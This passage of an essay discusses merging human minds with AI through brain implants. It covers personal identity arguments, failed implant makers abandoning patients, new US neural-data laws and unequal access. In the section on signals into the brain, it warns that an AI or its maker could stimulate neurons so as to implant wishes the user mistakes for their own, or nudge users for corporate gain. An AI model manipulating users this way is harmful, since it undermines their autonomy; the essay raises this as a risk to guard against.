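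But Otto's notebook has no goals, and it contains only what he put there. If his landlord rewrote the addresses every night, Otto would trust them just as automatically and go wherever the landlord wanted. The notebook might still be part of his mind by Clark and Chalmers's standard, and that would be the problem, because something can be part of a person without being under that person's control, as a stammer is.

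People who fear irrelevance want to know whether anything would be different if the human half of the pair had wanted something else. Treating the woman and her AI as one extended mind doesn't answer that. It can make the worry disappear by definition, because the combined person influences the fund even if the woman's own wishes make no difference.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Chalmers has also defended a more radical kind of merging, in which chips gradually replace the brain. Suppose surgeons replace neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, until no neurons are left. Throughout, the person behaves as before and reports that nothing has changed. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would either vanish when a single neuron was replaced, which seems arbitrary, or fade while the person sincerely insisted that their experience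 was as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that consciousness would probably survive.

The philosopher Schneider (2019), in *The Future of the Mind*, is much less sure. She imagines someone who adds a chip to improve their working memory, adds another years later to connect to the internet, and keeps going. "At what point will you even be you?" she asks. On her account, people who merge with AI to survive the arrival of superintelligence might end their lives without anyone noticing, because what remained would still claim to be them. According to Futurism, she wrote in the Financial Times that merging could amount to "suicide for the human mind". She also thinks it is too early to say whether microchips can support consciousness. If they can't, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness would leave something that behaved like the person but felt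 nothing.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Chalmers's argument depends on every chip doing exactly what the neuron it replaces did. An enhancement is useful only because it does something different, so even if his argument is sound, it doesn't show that an enhanced person survives.

Schneider accepts that a few chips would do little harm. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, she told The Next Web (2019) that any line, whether at 15% or 75% of the brain, seems arbitrary. This makes it hard to know when to stop, but it isn't much of an argument that the person dies. Childhood has no exact last day either, yet most people think they are the same person they were at five. Parfit himself concluded that whether memories, intentions and character carry on matters much more than whether the result is strictly the same person.

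Merging could also shrink the human share without removing any neurons. If the silicon part were a hundred times as large as the brain, as McConaghy imagines, the brain would supply about 1% of the combined capacity. Kitamura's model assigns no identity risk to this kind of merging, because in that model the risk grows only with the amount of added brain tissue. This seems to understate the risk, since what an AI kept telling someone could change her character as much as new cells could.

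Doctors have already faced a version of this problem. In a Dutch case published in 2004, deep brain stimulation relieved a 62-year-old man's severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and he got into serious financial and legal trouble. With the stimulator off, he was calm but bedridden. The doctors switched it off, judged him competent to decide, and asked which life he preferred. He chose the stimulator and went to live in a psychiatric hospital. They could ask him because his brain still worked well enough without the stimulator for him to decide. A person who had relied on an AI since childhood might not be able to make such a decision without it.

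### Signals into the brain

Once an interface can write to the brain, the AI can also use it to influence the person. People have a lot of practice at resisting verbal persuasion, since their ancestors dealt with liars too. But as niplav notes, nothing comparable prepared the brain to resist an opponent that could stimulate neurons directly. A read-only device would avoid this danger, though an AI could still use what it read to learn how to persuade its user.

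There is some evidence that electrical stimulation can produce something that feels like one's own will. In 2009, French researchers reported that stimulating one brain region in patients who were awake during surgery gave them a strong desire to move a hand, lip or foot. With more current, the patients believed they had moved, although their muscles had not contracted. Existing implants are far too crude to give anyone an opinion. If a future implant could, its wearer would have trouble telling that opinion from their own, and would pass the disconnection test while transmitting wishes that the AI had given them.

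This could happen even if the AI had no ambitions of its own. Erler and Müller warn that a company could program an AI adviser to nudge users towards whatever suited the company or its partners, and that outsiders might hijack an interface. Marcello Ienca, a professor of AI ethics and neuroscience, says that advertisers now have to infer people's intentions from their behaviour, whereas brain data would let them see those intentions directly. The Bloomberg columnist who quotes him in Mint concludes that whether people benefit from joining their minds to machines depends largely on who controls the interface.

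Responsibility would also become harder to assign. Suppose a wheelchair runs someone over, and the log shows that the command came from the user's brain. Erler and Müller ask whether an automatic thought that the user could barely control might have triggered the command. If so, it is much less clear that the user, rather than just their brain, caused the accident.

### When the manufacturer goes out of business

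A person merged with AI would depend on the company that maintained the AI, and companies that make implants have often failed. Russo's *Help in a technological no-man's land* describes several cases collected by George Kouvas and colleagues at the University of Basel. NeuroControl had given 250 people with paralysed limbs some ability to grip before it closed in 2001. Nuvectra went bankrupt after 3,000 people had received its implant for chronic pain. When Autonomic Technologies ran out of money in late 2019, more than 700 people lost the software that controlled their implants for cluster headaches. One of them, the electrical engineer Markus Möllmann-Bohle, has kept his implant working with great effort. Most of the others are in severe pain again.

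Patients may not hear from the company when it abandons their implant. Terry Byland, who had a Second Sight retinal implant in each eye and had served as a spokesman for the technology, learned second-hand in 2020 that the company had abandoned it, according to Science Friday. More than 350 people had received the company's implants. Sandberg writes that participants in the Dobelle project, an early trial of artificial vision, had paid up to $200,000 to take part and felt a profound sense of loss when their devices failed or the study ended.

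This can happen even if the company survives. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* explains that insurers can refuse to pay for a new battery after a trial because the device is still experimental. *Consent in flux* cites interviews with 23 researchers and 21 patients that found no clear standard for whether participants should keep their implants when a trial ends.

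Kouvas says neural implants become part of people's identities far more than other treatments do. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman, had an experimental implant that warned her of epileptic seizures. When its maker ran out of money, she and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy the device, but surgeons removed it anyway. She said she had lost a part of herself. Her implant only gave warnings. Someone whose AI did 99% of their thinking would lose far more if the company shut down its servers, and would find it very hard to refuse a price rise. Kouvas wants manufacturers to plan for their own exit from the start and to share technical standards, so that another firm could take over.

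### What the new laws protect

Lawmakers have begun to act, mainly on privacy. Colorado passed the first American law on neural data in 2024, and California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont have followed, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*.

The laws differ in what they cover. Connecticut protects only information from the central nervous system, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* explains. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) reports that Vermont's consumer law uses the same definition and applies to companies that process neural data from as few as 3,000 people. It adds that the law exempts health information already covered by federal privacy rules, so the law may not apply to some medical implants.

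California has gone further in the workplace by barring employers, from January 2027, from using AI surveillance tools to collect neural data, including signals from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. Employers already use brain sensors to check whether truck drivers and miners are alert, and Jefferson Public Radio's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reports fears that managers could one day use brain data in salary negotiations or to stop workers from forming a union. Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026) notes that the law has an exception for safety and a maximum penalty of $500 per violation. If each monitored worker counted as one violation, an employer monitoring 1,000 workers would risk $500,000, which a large company could treat as a business expense.

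These rules mostly govern information taken from the brain. An exception is Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which the governor signed in May. It recognises a right to protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity and from unauthorised changes to mental functions critical to personality. The act sets no penalties and defines none of these terms, but it asks an advisory council to propose definitions by January 2027.

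UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology is broader still, but it isn't binding. Inside Privacy reports that the recommendation asks governments to ban manipulative uses of neural data in recommender systems and any marketing that uses neurotechnology on people while they sleep. Even if every country adopted these rules, they would protect a user from the company but wouldn't make the AI do what the user wanted.

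### People without implants

If interfaces did let people keep their influence, people without one would still face the loss of influence that advocates fear for everyone. Musk wants to make interfaces widely available. Axios quotes him as hoping for a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations don't hold a monopoly on it. UNESCO also wants broad access, and calls on governments to prohibit any direct or indirect pressure to use enhancements.

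Those two aims are hard to combine. Once many people had useful implants, employers would prefer to hire them, and everyone else would be under pressure to get one even if nobody ordered them to. Armies might well order soldiers to get one. Musk argues for the technology on the grounds that people who don't use it will fall behind, and that prospect is itself a strong indirect pressure.

Giving everyone the same implant wouldn't make them equal either, because most of the new ability would come from the computers it connects to, and richer users could afford more of them. Kulveit similarly expects companies to have better AI representatives than individuals have.
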